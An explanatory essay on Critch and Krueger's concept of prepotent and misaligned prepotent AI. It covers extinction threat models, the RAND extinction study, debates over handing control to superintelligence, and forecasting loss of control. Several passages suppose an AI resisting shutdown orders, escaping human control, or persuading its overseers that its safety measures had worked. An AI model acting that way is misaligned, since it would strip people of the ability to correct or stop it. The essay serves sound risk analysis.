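People could not stop the changes a prepotent AI caused, but they might survive them. Critch and Krueger call such an AI misaligned only if its deployment would make human survival impossible. By this definition, an AI that kept everyone in a comfortable prison forever would not be a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), even if the prisoners hated it.

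### Why the line is at survival

Alignment is hard to define for humanity as a whole because people want different things. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes an interview in which Critch imagines many AI systems serving many people, some of whom quickly get rich while others quickly get poor. People would disagree about whether those systems are aligned. Critch thinks that debate is important, but that people don't need to have it before asking whether AI led to human extinction.

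Critch and Krueger add that even one person's preferences are often vague and changeable, whereas extinction is comparatively easy to agree on.

Unfortunately, this definition of "misaligned" covers far less than most readers would expect. A company could truthfully say that its prepotent AI was not misaligned while the AI ran a permanent dictatorship. Critch and Krueger accept that a different definition might make sense in discussions less focused on survival, and suggest keeping the name "unsurvivable AI" for the lethal kind. That name is clearer, and it's a pity they didn't use it throughout.

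### Is every unsurvivable AI prepotent?

Critch and Krueger treat any unsurvivable AI as "automatically prepotent" but don't explain why. Presumably, such a system meets the impact condition because making the Earth deadly to people is at least as significant as anything people have done to it. It must also meet the unstoppability condition, because if people could stop or reverse the change, they could survive.

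The part about stopping has a gap. Suppose automated factories that everyone depends on for food are slowly poisoning the air. People will suffocate if the factories keep running and starve if they are shut down. Humanity can't survive either way, but it can stop the factories. On the strict reading of "unstoppable", which ignores the harm caused by stopping a system, the factories are therefore unsurvivable but not prepotent.

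The feasible-effort reading avoids the problem, since nobody would call extinction bearable. Critch and Krueger could also avoid it by counting extinction as part of the transformation, because neither choice would prevent extinction. A real famine would probably leave some survivors, so the gap matters more for the logic than for policy.

### Extinction that people could have prevented

Critch and Krueger also describe "extinctive" AI, which would lead humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every step. They give no example, but one could be AI that lowers birth rates. Suppose AI companions are so pleasant that each generation is half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would dwindle to one in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Until almost the end, people could save the species by having more children.

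Critch and Krueger place extinctive AI between prepotent AI and MPAI, which means people can't stop the AI but can still save themselves. The companions fit that description only if nobody could switch them off. If people could switch them off but never did, humanity would die out because of an AI that wasn't prepotent, and a government that watched only for prepotence would miss the danger.

### Five routes to a lethal deployment

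Critch and Krueger use a series of questions about the developers of a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) to sort the ways it could come into use. Each category covers only cases that the earlier ones leave out.

- In uncoordinated development, no single team is responsible for the lethal system.
- In unrecognised prepotence, a team does not realise that its system is unstoppable or will become so.
- In unrecognised misalignment, a team knows that people could not stop its system but wrongly believes that they could survive it.
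- In involuntary deployment, a team knows the danger, but an accident, a theft or the system's own actions put it into use against the team's wishes.
- In voluntary deployment, a team knowingly allows the release out of indifference, malice or confusion.

Involuntary deployment can occur without any change in the AI. For example, people might be able to live alongside a powerful system until a war destroyed the resources they needed to cope with it. The system would then become unsurvivable unless it adjusted to their weakened state.

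Some social conditions make these routes more likely. Developers racing each other may spend less on safety and security. People who leave most physical and mental work to machines may get worse at both, and then mishandle dangerous technology they have inherited. Public discussion can also deteriorate. Critch and Krueger worry that too many false alarms would stop people from listening, and that fear of spreading dangerous information would keep safety researchers from working together.

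### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger think that a prepotent AI would probably be lethal if nobody tried to make it safe. Their "Human Fragility Argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. People need oxygen, liquid water and digestible food, and can survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
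2. Most possible future states of the Earth are therefore unsurvivable.
3. A prepotent AI would change the whole Earth, and people could not stop or reverse the change.
4. Unless somebody works to keep the Earth habitable, nothing makes the AI's changes likely to stay within human limits.
5. So a prepotent AI that nobody had tried to make safe would probably be unsurvivable.

Critch and Krueger rely on the fourth step, though they don't state it in those words, when they compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet. Almost any random planet would kill an unprotected visitor.

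Developers choose which AI systems to build. Most possible mixtures of chemicals would make a terrible dinner, yet most restaurant meals are safe because cooks choose their ingredients. Likewise, we can infer very little about the danger from the share of possible Earths that people could survive until we know how developers choose their systems. Critch and Krueger partly accept this. They say the risk depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, which in turn depends on how hard people work on safety, and they leave open how much work would be enough.

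Choosing among AI systems protects people only from faults that show up while they are still choosing. A customer can tell whether an AI system runs a factory well this year, but not whether a million such factories would leave the planet habitable in a century. People didn't choose industrial technology at random, yet it warmed the planet as a side effect.

Waste heat shows how ordinary growth could become lethal. People use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose an unstoppable machine economy ran on nuclear fusion, started at that level, and increased its power use by 10% a year. After 97 years it would be using:

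20 × 1.1⁹⁷ ≈ 207,000 terawatts

The Earth absorbs only about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so people would have died of the heat long before then. This could happen without anyone intending it and with every factory working as designed. The example is more persuasive than counting possible Earths because it identifies a cause. But it assumes that the growth continues, and the machines might slow down to avoid overheating. That would help people only if the machines' heat limit were lower than the limit for humans.

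Critch and Krueger also point out that each particular way of making the Earth unsurvivable may be unlikely while the chance of at least one of them is much higher. Suppose survival depends on 20 conditions and an AI has a 2% chance of violating each. If the risks are independent, the chance that it violates at least one is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The risks might not be independent. An AI system that kept the air breathable for people's sake would probably protect the water too. If it either protected all 20 conditions or neglected all 20, the overall risk would be only 2%. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on whether developers can give a system a general aim of keeping people alive, or have to think of every condition separately.

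*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic. It argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, and would be very unlikely to subjugate or eradicate them. This is reasonable for agents that can hurt each other, but it applies much less well to prepotent AI, because people who can't stop a system have less to bargain with. A system that avoided people could also still harm them by changing the air they breathe.

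### Can people run dangerous systems safely for ever?

Critch and Krueger cite two bodies of research with very different implications for whether a prepotent AI could stay safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that people should expect serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the parts interact in unforeseen ways and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, catastrophe would be the normal result.

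Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They found that some organisations run hazardous systems for decades without a disaster. Air traffic control and aircraft carriers are the usual examples.

That record is impressive, but it depends on practices that prepotence would remove. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing, and the crew learns from each near miss. Nobody could halt a prepotent AI's transformation of the Earth, and its first serious mistake might leave no one to learn from it. Perrow's theory doesn't settle the matter either, because the AI might be much better than people at monitoring itself.

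A safety record of several decades is also too short. Fifty years without an accident would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 6%. Even a risk of 0.1% a year would give a 63% chance of at least one accident in a thousand years. Critch and Krueger ask whether people could manage a prepotent AI safely "over the indefinite future", and no human organisation has a safety record nearly long enough to answer that.

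### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who also assessed ways to fight a rogue AI, led a study of whether AI could kill everyone. He described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to wipe them out, then looked for scenarios that would disprove this.

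In the first of the three scenarios they considered, an AI system starts a nuclear war. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

Engineered diseases worried the researchers more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, but an AI system might combine several diseases to get closer to 100%.

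The third scenario is deliberate climate change. People could probably find somewhere to live on a much warmer planet, perhaps near the poles, but an AI system might make the whole Earth uninhabitable by mass-producing gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does.

To carry out any of these plans, an AI system would need to control important physical equipment, get people to help unknowingly, and keep itself running after people were gone. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the conclusion that causing extinction is possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer wants stronger safety measures and planning, and does not think halting AI research is the answer.

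The study is good evidence against the common assumption that any sufficiently hostile AI could easily kill everyone. It also suggests that some people could survive on an Earth that most of us would call ruined, which slightly weakens the second step of the fragility argument.

The RAND analysis is much weaker evidence that people would survive a *prepotent* AI, because its scenarios mostly involve a deliberate attack, after which survivors might rebuild. The fragility argument is about side effects that continue. If 800,000 people survived a pandemic but the machines went on heating the planet, the survivors would have nowhere to rebuild.

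### Should anyone build a benign prepotent AI?

A prepotent AI could in principle be good for people. It might cure diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a lethal AI. Nobody could stop it, including a thief or a future dictator.

Critch would prefer never to deploy an AI that humans can't stop, even a protective one, because any mistake would be irreversible. Doctors can correct bad advice from a hospital's AI system and compensate the patients, but if a prepotent AI is slightly wrong about what people need, they may have to live with the error permanently, or may die from it. Critch and Krueger also ask why people wouldn't build "highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead".

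That question is hard to answer if the benefit is a cure for cancer, since a medical AI doesn't need to be unstoppable. It is easier to answer if the benefit is protection from other AI, because a protective AI that its enemies could switch off would not protect anyone for long.

Whether to deploy a protective AI now or wait depends on how much research would reduce its risk and how dangerous the wait would be. Suppose a protective AI deployed today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and each year without it carries a 0.5% chance that somebody else deploys a lethal system. Waiting another year is worthwhile if a year of research would reduce the 10% by at least about half a percentage point. If research made no progress, waiting 21 years would be about as dangerous as deploying the protective AI now.

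These numbers are invented, but "not yet" is easier to defend than "never" on almost any numbers. But the calculation covers only extinction. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of self-government would be terrible even if everyone lived has a much stronger reason to say "never".

Another objection to Critch's view is that permanently preventing everyone from building prepotent AI would require a treaty that nobody could escape, and whatever enforced that treaty would itself be prepotent.

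This confuses withstanding some people with withstanding everyone. A ban has to hold against the minority who want to break it, while a prepotent AI could hold out even if all of humanity agreed to stop it. A ban enforced by human inspectors would end as soon as everyone agreed to end it, because the inspectors would stop enforcing it. For example, the Montreal Protocol has restrained whole industries for decades, but governments could still repeal it.

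The objection is stronger when it concerns whether a ban would last. If people could lift the ban, and there were a 1% chance each year that they would, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Human inspectors might also be too slow to catch somebody who could train a dangerous system in a few days. Governments might then give the job to automated monitors with the power to shut down computers anywhere, and those monitors could become prepotent if nobody kept a way to turn them off.

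A middle option is a protective AI strong enough to resist any one country but built to shut down if three-quarters of the world's governments ordered it to. As long as the shutdown worked, this AI would not be prepotent, because a world in full agreement could stop it. It would still provide most of the protection that supporters of a benign prepotent AI want. Its weakness is that it could resist the order, so the safeguard depends on its continuing to comply. Even so, it seems a better goal than a protector with no off switch.

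### Would an aligned superintelligence stay under control?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubts that people could keep any such arrangement working with a superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that people have meaningful control only if they can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, for three reasons.

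One reason to expect trouble is that control is adversarial, and people would be competing with a system that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Another is that races between developers and the economic pressure to delegate to AI would undermine any safeguards people designed. These are good reasons, but people could in principle reduce those pressures, and a system that really shared their aims would have less reason to fight them.

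Aguirre's remaining reason, which applies even if alignment is perfect, is that a superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply than people that human control would be impossible or meaningless. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that such systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. A system running 365 times faster would do a year's thinking every day. If a committee took a week to review one of its plans, the system would do another seven years' worth of work in the meantime. The committee could still reject the plan, but it would be relying on the system to explain what the plan involved.

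This is a serious problem for the middle option, because governments will order a shutdown only if they know that something is wrong. But people can avoid prepotence without meeting Aguirre's full standard, since they can stop a machine without understanding how it works. Of Aguirre's five requirements, only emergency shutdown bears closely on whether a system is unstoppable, and it depends least on keeping up with the system's reasoning. An aligned superintelligence might therefore escape most human control without becoming prepotent, provided it would reliably stop when asked and people could live without it.

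### The argument of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should voluntarily hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard, where he said the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thought people in the industry agreed that this was inevitable, not that it was good, and he urged the audience to reject the idea.

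Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting someone who was building AI at a large laboratory and held roughly this view. This person thought that once superintelligence existed, the only option was for a benevolent AI to rule over permanently disempowered people. It was not the future he preferred, but he said it was still much better than everyone dying.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, and wanted technology that gave all people more agency (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

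Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. In past remarks that Mills collected, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

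Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports him saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He entirely opposed AI governing people, but had mixed views on AI completing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought developers might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

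Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk was more fatalistic. Mills reports that he again compared people living with superintelligence to "pet Labradors", although he has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

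The distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible, but restricting AI systems to completing tasks would not prevent prepotence. People could continue to govern themselves and still come to depend on these systems so heavily that they could not turn them off.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in November that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", a phrase Amodei also used about AI government. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen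 as safety methods and human abilities improved.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen if a laboratory broke it. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity alone is a poor guide to prepotence, because a small model that copied itself from device to device could stay well within any perplexity limit and still be very hard to remove.

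Amodei and Altman both oppose an AI government, but their companies are still trying to build much more capable systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but thinks opposition is not enough. In *AI #197* (2026), he predicts very strong pressure towards a handover once superintelligence exists, because every known alternative looks even worse in some way. If nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, he argues, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. That conclusion is hard to avoid unless one rejects his prediction, which would require describing an arrangement in which people could still take their decisions back after years of letting a superintelligence make them.

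## How does prepotent AI differ from transformative AI and AGI as a forecasting target?

People who want to predict when humanity might lose the power to take decisions back from AI usually forecast transformative AI or AGI. A forecast of transformative AI is about how much AI will change the world, and a forecast of AGI is about what AI will be able to do. Neither covers whether people could still stop the AI, which is half of the definition of prepotent AI.

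### What each term measures

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of transformative AI. The rough one is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one covers AI that fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
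- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to hire people.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. An AI that could do most jobs at a competitive price would meet the detailed definition as soon as it existed, before it had changed anything.

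Many readers took Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI to mean something much smaller than he intended. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. In his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war.

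Definitions of AGI vary more. The DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, defines it in its opening essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Shane Legg, who helped launch the institute, has also described an easier standard, an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (both quoted in *Google just rewrote the rules for AGI*). A system that was better than people at most paid work but could not learn a simple new card game would meet OpenAI's definition but not the DeepMind Institute's.

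These differences already affect claims about whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Legg thought it was too early to say so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models. A forecast that AGI will arrive by some year therefore means very little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

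Some forecasters use one target to predict another. Open Philanthropy published a framework for predicting transformative AI, then adapted it to predict AGI, which it defined as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. This is reasonable if the two arrive close together, but the definitions don't guarantee that they will.

The post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* criticizes the terms AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI for leaving open which capabilities would cause humanity to lose control. Prepotence leaves this open too, since a system can be prepotent through fast copying, scientific skill or something nobody has thought of. But a forecast of prepotence is at least about the loss of control itself.

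### Does the nesting hold?

Critch and Krueger treat misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) as a subset of prepotent AI, which is itself a subset of transformative AI. Prepotent AI therefore cannot arrive before transformative AI, and MPAI cannot arrive before prepotent AI. People may still be able to reverse the effects of a transformative AI, but they could at most redirect the effects of a prepotent AI, and they could not survive the effects of an MPAI.

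The impact condition for prepotent AI requires a larger change than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI does, because humanity's total impact includes both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's definition also has no upper limit, so it should be safer to treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI. But the comparison works only if both definitions measure the same kind of change.

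Prepotent AI systems may not all be transformative. Critch and Krueger's definition is about humanity's habitat, while Muehlhauser's charts are about human lives. If unstoppable machines covered the deep ocean floor with a trillion tonnes of concrete, roughly the mass of everything people have built, and otherwise left people alone, they would be prepotent. But if incomes and life expectancy stayed the same, few historians would compare the change to the industrial revolution, so the machines would not be transformative. The example is far-fetched, since almost any change that large would affect people, but it shows that the definitions alone don't make every prepotent system transformative.

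A more serious problem arises when forecasters define transformative AI by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, described it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. If the economy normally grows by 3% a year, it would then grow by about 30%. A self-copying machine that consumed the world's farmland would be prepotent, but it would shrink the economy, so it would not count as transformative. Under this definition, prepotent AI is no longer a subset of transformative AI, and the exceptions are the cases that worry people most.

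Prepotence also depends on what a system would do if deployed, so an AI on an isolated computer can be prepotent without having brought about a transition. Prepotent AI is therefore a subset of transformative AI only if "transformative" also describes what a system would do after deployment, which is how Critch and Krueger use the word.

With Karnofsky's rough definition, read broadly and in that hypothetical sense, the nesting seems sound enough to use. It then gives forecasters a simple check. For any date, the chances that each event will have happened by then must satisfy:

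P(MPAI) ≤ P(prepotent) ≤ P(transformative)

Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance by a certain date and prepotent AI a 40% chance by the same date has made a mistake. The nesting also lets a forecaster split the question in two:

P(prepotent) = P(transformative) × P(prepotent, given transformative)

If the same person thought that, given transformative AI by that date, there was a 20% chance of prepotent AI by then too, their estimate for prepotent AI would be 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. (These numbers are illustrative.) An estimate for transformative AI therefore sets an upper limit on the estimate for prepotent AI. An estimate for AGI sets no such limit, because a system might be prepotent without general intelligence.

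People would not necessarily notice the events in the order they happen. A deployment event happens when a system goes into use, and its effects come later. If a lethal self-copying machine escaped on a Monday, all three events would happen that day, but someone watching for large changes to the planet might see nothing for weeks. Open Philanthropy allowed for such a delay in its 2016 forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Muehlhauser explains that the transformation might not have happened by then, but might only be more or less "locked in".

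### Cases that separate the terms

The cases below are hypothetical. For transformative AI, they use Karnofsky's rough definition.

| Case | AGI? | Transformative? | Prepotent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory runs an AGI in one building and can switch it off | Yes | Not yet | No |
| AI does most of the world's paid work, but people keep the skills and equipment to take over again | Depends on the definition | Yes | No |
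| A tiny machine that can do nothing except copy itself covers the planet faster than people can destroy it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A scheduling program runs the world's food supply so completely that switching it off would cause a famine | No | Probably | Not on the strict reading, but possibly on the feasible-effort reading |
| An AGI builds its own power stations and factories, and can defeat any attempt to shut them down | Yes | Yes | Yes |

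An AGI in a laboratory might already be transformative on Karnofsky's detailed definition, because it could do most jobs even if nobody was using it for them. But its existence alone would not mean that people had lost control. A forecaster who dated the danger from the arrival of AGI might be years too early.

The copying machine creates the opposite problem, because someone who watched only for AGI would miss it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly criticize terms such as AGI and "human-level AI" for implying that only human-like or very general systems deserve much concern.

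The economy in the second row is probably what most people hope for. It would change life as much as the industrial revolution did, and people could still withdraw the AI if they regretted it. A forecast of transformative AI would not distinguish this economy from the self-copying machine.

### What could a forecaster observe?

Researchers can test for AGI, though they disagree about which test to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell) describes a Google DeepMind framework that measures a system on ten cognitive faculties, using tasks held out of its training. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Hassabis has suggested an "Einstein Test", which a system would pass if it could derive general relativity knowing only what people knew in 1911 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis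 Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

Test results can still be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard testing software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. But people who doubt a result can change the setup and run the test again.

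A transformation is also observable, but it would take time to show up in incomes, life expectancy and energy use. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates a 25% chance that AGI would take less than three years to spread through society and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten.

Unstoppability is much harder to observe. Stopping a system would show that it was stoppable, but a failed attempt would show only that one attempt did not work. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence, though the next attempt might still succeed. A failed attempt by a few governments also would not show that humanity as a whole could not stop the system, which is what the definition requires.

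A direct test of prepotence would mean deploying the system and risking a failure that nobody could recover from, so forecasters understandably prefer to predict when capabilities will arrive. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, later revised its dates for autonomous AI research and superintelligence, he did not try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity.

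### A sample question, and where it breaks

A forecasting question needs a closing date and rules that let a stranger decide the answer. A question about prepotence might look like this:

> Will prepotent AI be in use by the closing date? The answer is Yes if, by then, (1) an AI system has changed the Earth at least as much as humanity has, measured by both the mass of manufactured objects and the area of heavily used land, and (2) governments representing 90% of the world's people have tried for a year to stop or reverse the change and failed. A panel of five scientists will decide.

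The rules require the change to have happened already, while the definition is about what a deployed system would do. If someone released an unstoppable system a month before the closing date, the correct answer under the definition would be Yes, but the panel would have to say No. Extending the deadline would not fix this, because a system could always be released just before the new deadline.

The second condition requires people to try to stop the system, and they might not. A system that made nearly everyone rich could be unstoppable without any government trying to stop it, and the panel would again have to answer No. The condition can also produce a false Yes, because governments might spend a year on half-hearted efforts against a system they could have shut down in a week if they had been willing to accept a recession.

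The panel may also be unable to measure the change. A lethal system would have killed the panelists, and a nonlethal one may control the satellites and databases they would use.

The possibility that nobody survives also distorts the forecasts. Forecasting competitions often use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Imagine that the real chance of prepotent AI by the closing date is 10%, made up of an 8% chance of a lethal system and a 2% chance of one that people survive. Nobody will calculate scores in the lethal cases. In the remaining 92%, the answer is Yes only 2% of the time in absolute terms, so the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is:

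0.02 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

A forecaster who believed the probability was 10% would do better by answering 2.2%. A betting market would have the same problem, because nobody would be left to collect on a correct bet on extinction.

One possible fix is to drop the requirement for an attempt and ask the panel whether people *could* stop the system. The panel could then answer in time, but forecasters would be predicting what five scientists will believe. That belief might be worth knowing if the scientists had studied the system carefully, but it would be a poor substitute for knowing whether people could actually stop the system.

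It is probably better to ask smaller questions that people can survive getting wrong. For example, in a planned exercise, will cloud companies in ten countries shut down every copy of a chosen AI agent within 24 hours? Because the agent would not be resisting, a failure would be alarming and a success only mildly reassuring. A forecaster could use several such results to estimate how likely a transformative AI is to be prepotent, then multiply that estimate by the chance of transformative AI.

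### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that forecasters should predict the "point of no return" rather than any of the usual milestones. This is the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. Someone choosing a career needs to know this date, because work that takes ten years to have an effect is useless if the point of no return is five years away.

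Kokotajlo gives three examples of how that day could come before any AI had taken over:

- A laboratory has a superhuman AGI that is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- Fairly weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development.
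- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

In each example, people could still stop the AI if they all agreed to, but they will not agree. A system meets the unstoppability condition only if people could not stop it even by acting together, so none of these systems has to be prepotent. The AI in the persuasion example is also not AGI, and it need not have transformed anything. The point of no return can therefore come before all the other milestones.

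For someone trying to prevent extinction, the point of no return could come after prepotent AI is deployed but before it becomes lethal. People who could no longer stop the AI might still be able to steer it away from changes that would kill them.

This makes Kokotajlo's date more useful than a date for prepotence to someone deciding what to do now. But it is an even worse subject for a shared forecast, because the date differs from person to person. A president with years left in office may still be able to change what happens long after a graduate student no longer can. If the president then loses an election, that president's date has passed, even though the AI hasn't changed. Prepotence doesn't have this problem because it is defined by what any group of people could do, including all of humanity.

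Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. In that case, any single date would be partly arbitrary. A forecaster could instead estimate how much a particular action, such as passing a law, would reduce the risk if taken this year, next year or in five years.

### Why not watch economic growth?

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth won't necessarily speed up before AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If so, growth may be an unreliable warning sign, even though governments already measure it.

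The argument is that faster growth and a point of no return may result from different AI capabilities, and each effect takes its own time to appear. For example, AI might become able to automate much of the economy in year 4, but companies might need five years to build factories and retrain staff. If AI becomes able to take over a government in year 5 and needs one year to do it, the takeover is complete in year 6, but growth does not rise until year 9. Anyone waiting for the growth figures would be three years too late, even though the economically useful capabilities came first.

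Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think something like this could happen. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a single system that secretly ran a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. A country might also keep its best AI for itself in a cold war, so that hardly any of it reached the market. And an unaligned AI might only need to persuade the people in charge that its safety measures had worked, which many of them would already want to believe, rather than conquer anyone.

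Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader objected that growth was already rising by 1700 and that data for individual countries would be more reliable. World population grew by about 0.18% a year in the period before 1700, twice the rate of the period before it, and by 0.41% a year from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that figures for the most advanced countries would be better than a world total, but thought most of the argument still held. That seems right, because a population growing at 0.41% a year takes about 170 years to double, and growth that slow would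 have given people very little warning of a European fleet.

The same history is also a reason to be cautious about declaring that a point of no return has passed. Most of the colonies Europeans held in 1700 later became independent, although independence did not undo the effects of colonisation.

Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a disaster, so at least some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth would speed up noticeably only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to do one of the things that would cause a point of no return. This reply shows only that growth could speed up too late to serve as a warning, and Kokotajlo accepts that it might instead speed up at the same time as the point of no return or years earlier.

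Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure. Share prices can rise as soon as investors expect profits, before any factories are built. But share prices depend on expected profits, and a company's AI could earn just as much whether or not anyone could still switch it off. Investors also have no financial reason to account for a disaster that would leave nobody to collect their money.

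## Is a decisive strategic advantage the same threshold?

An agent has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to achieve complete world domination. Writers on AI and international politics often treat this advantage as the point after which it is too late to change course, much as Critch and Krueger treat prepotence. But a government could have the advantage without its AI being prepotent, and an AI system could be prepotent even if nobody dominated the world.

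### Bostrom's argument from a fast lead

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to the book, Katja Grace (2014) splits Bostrom's question into whether a single AI project will gain such an advantage and whether the project will use it to form a singleton.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Each would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding an arms race.

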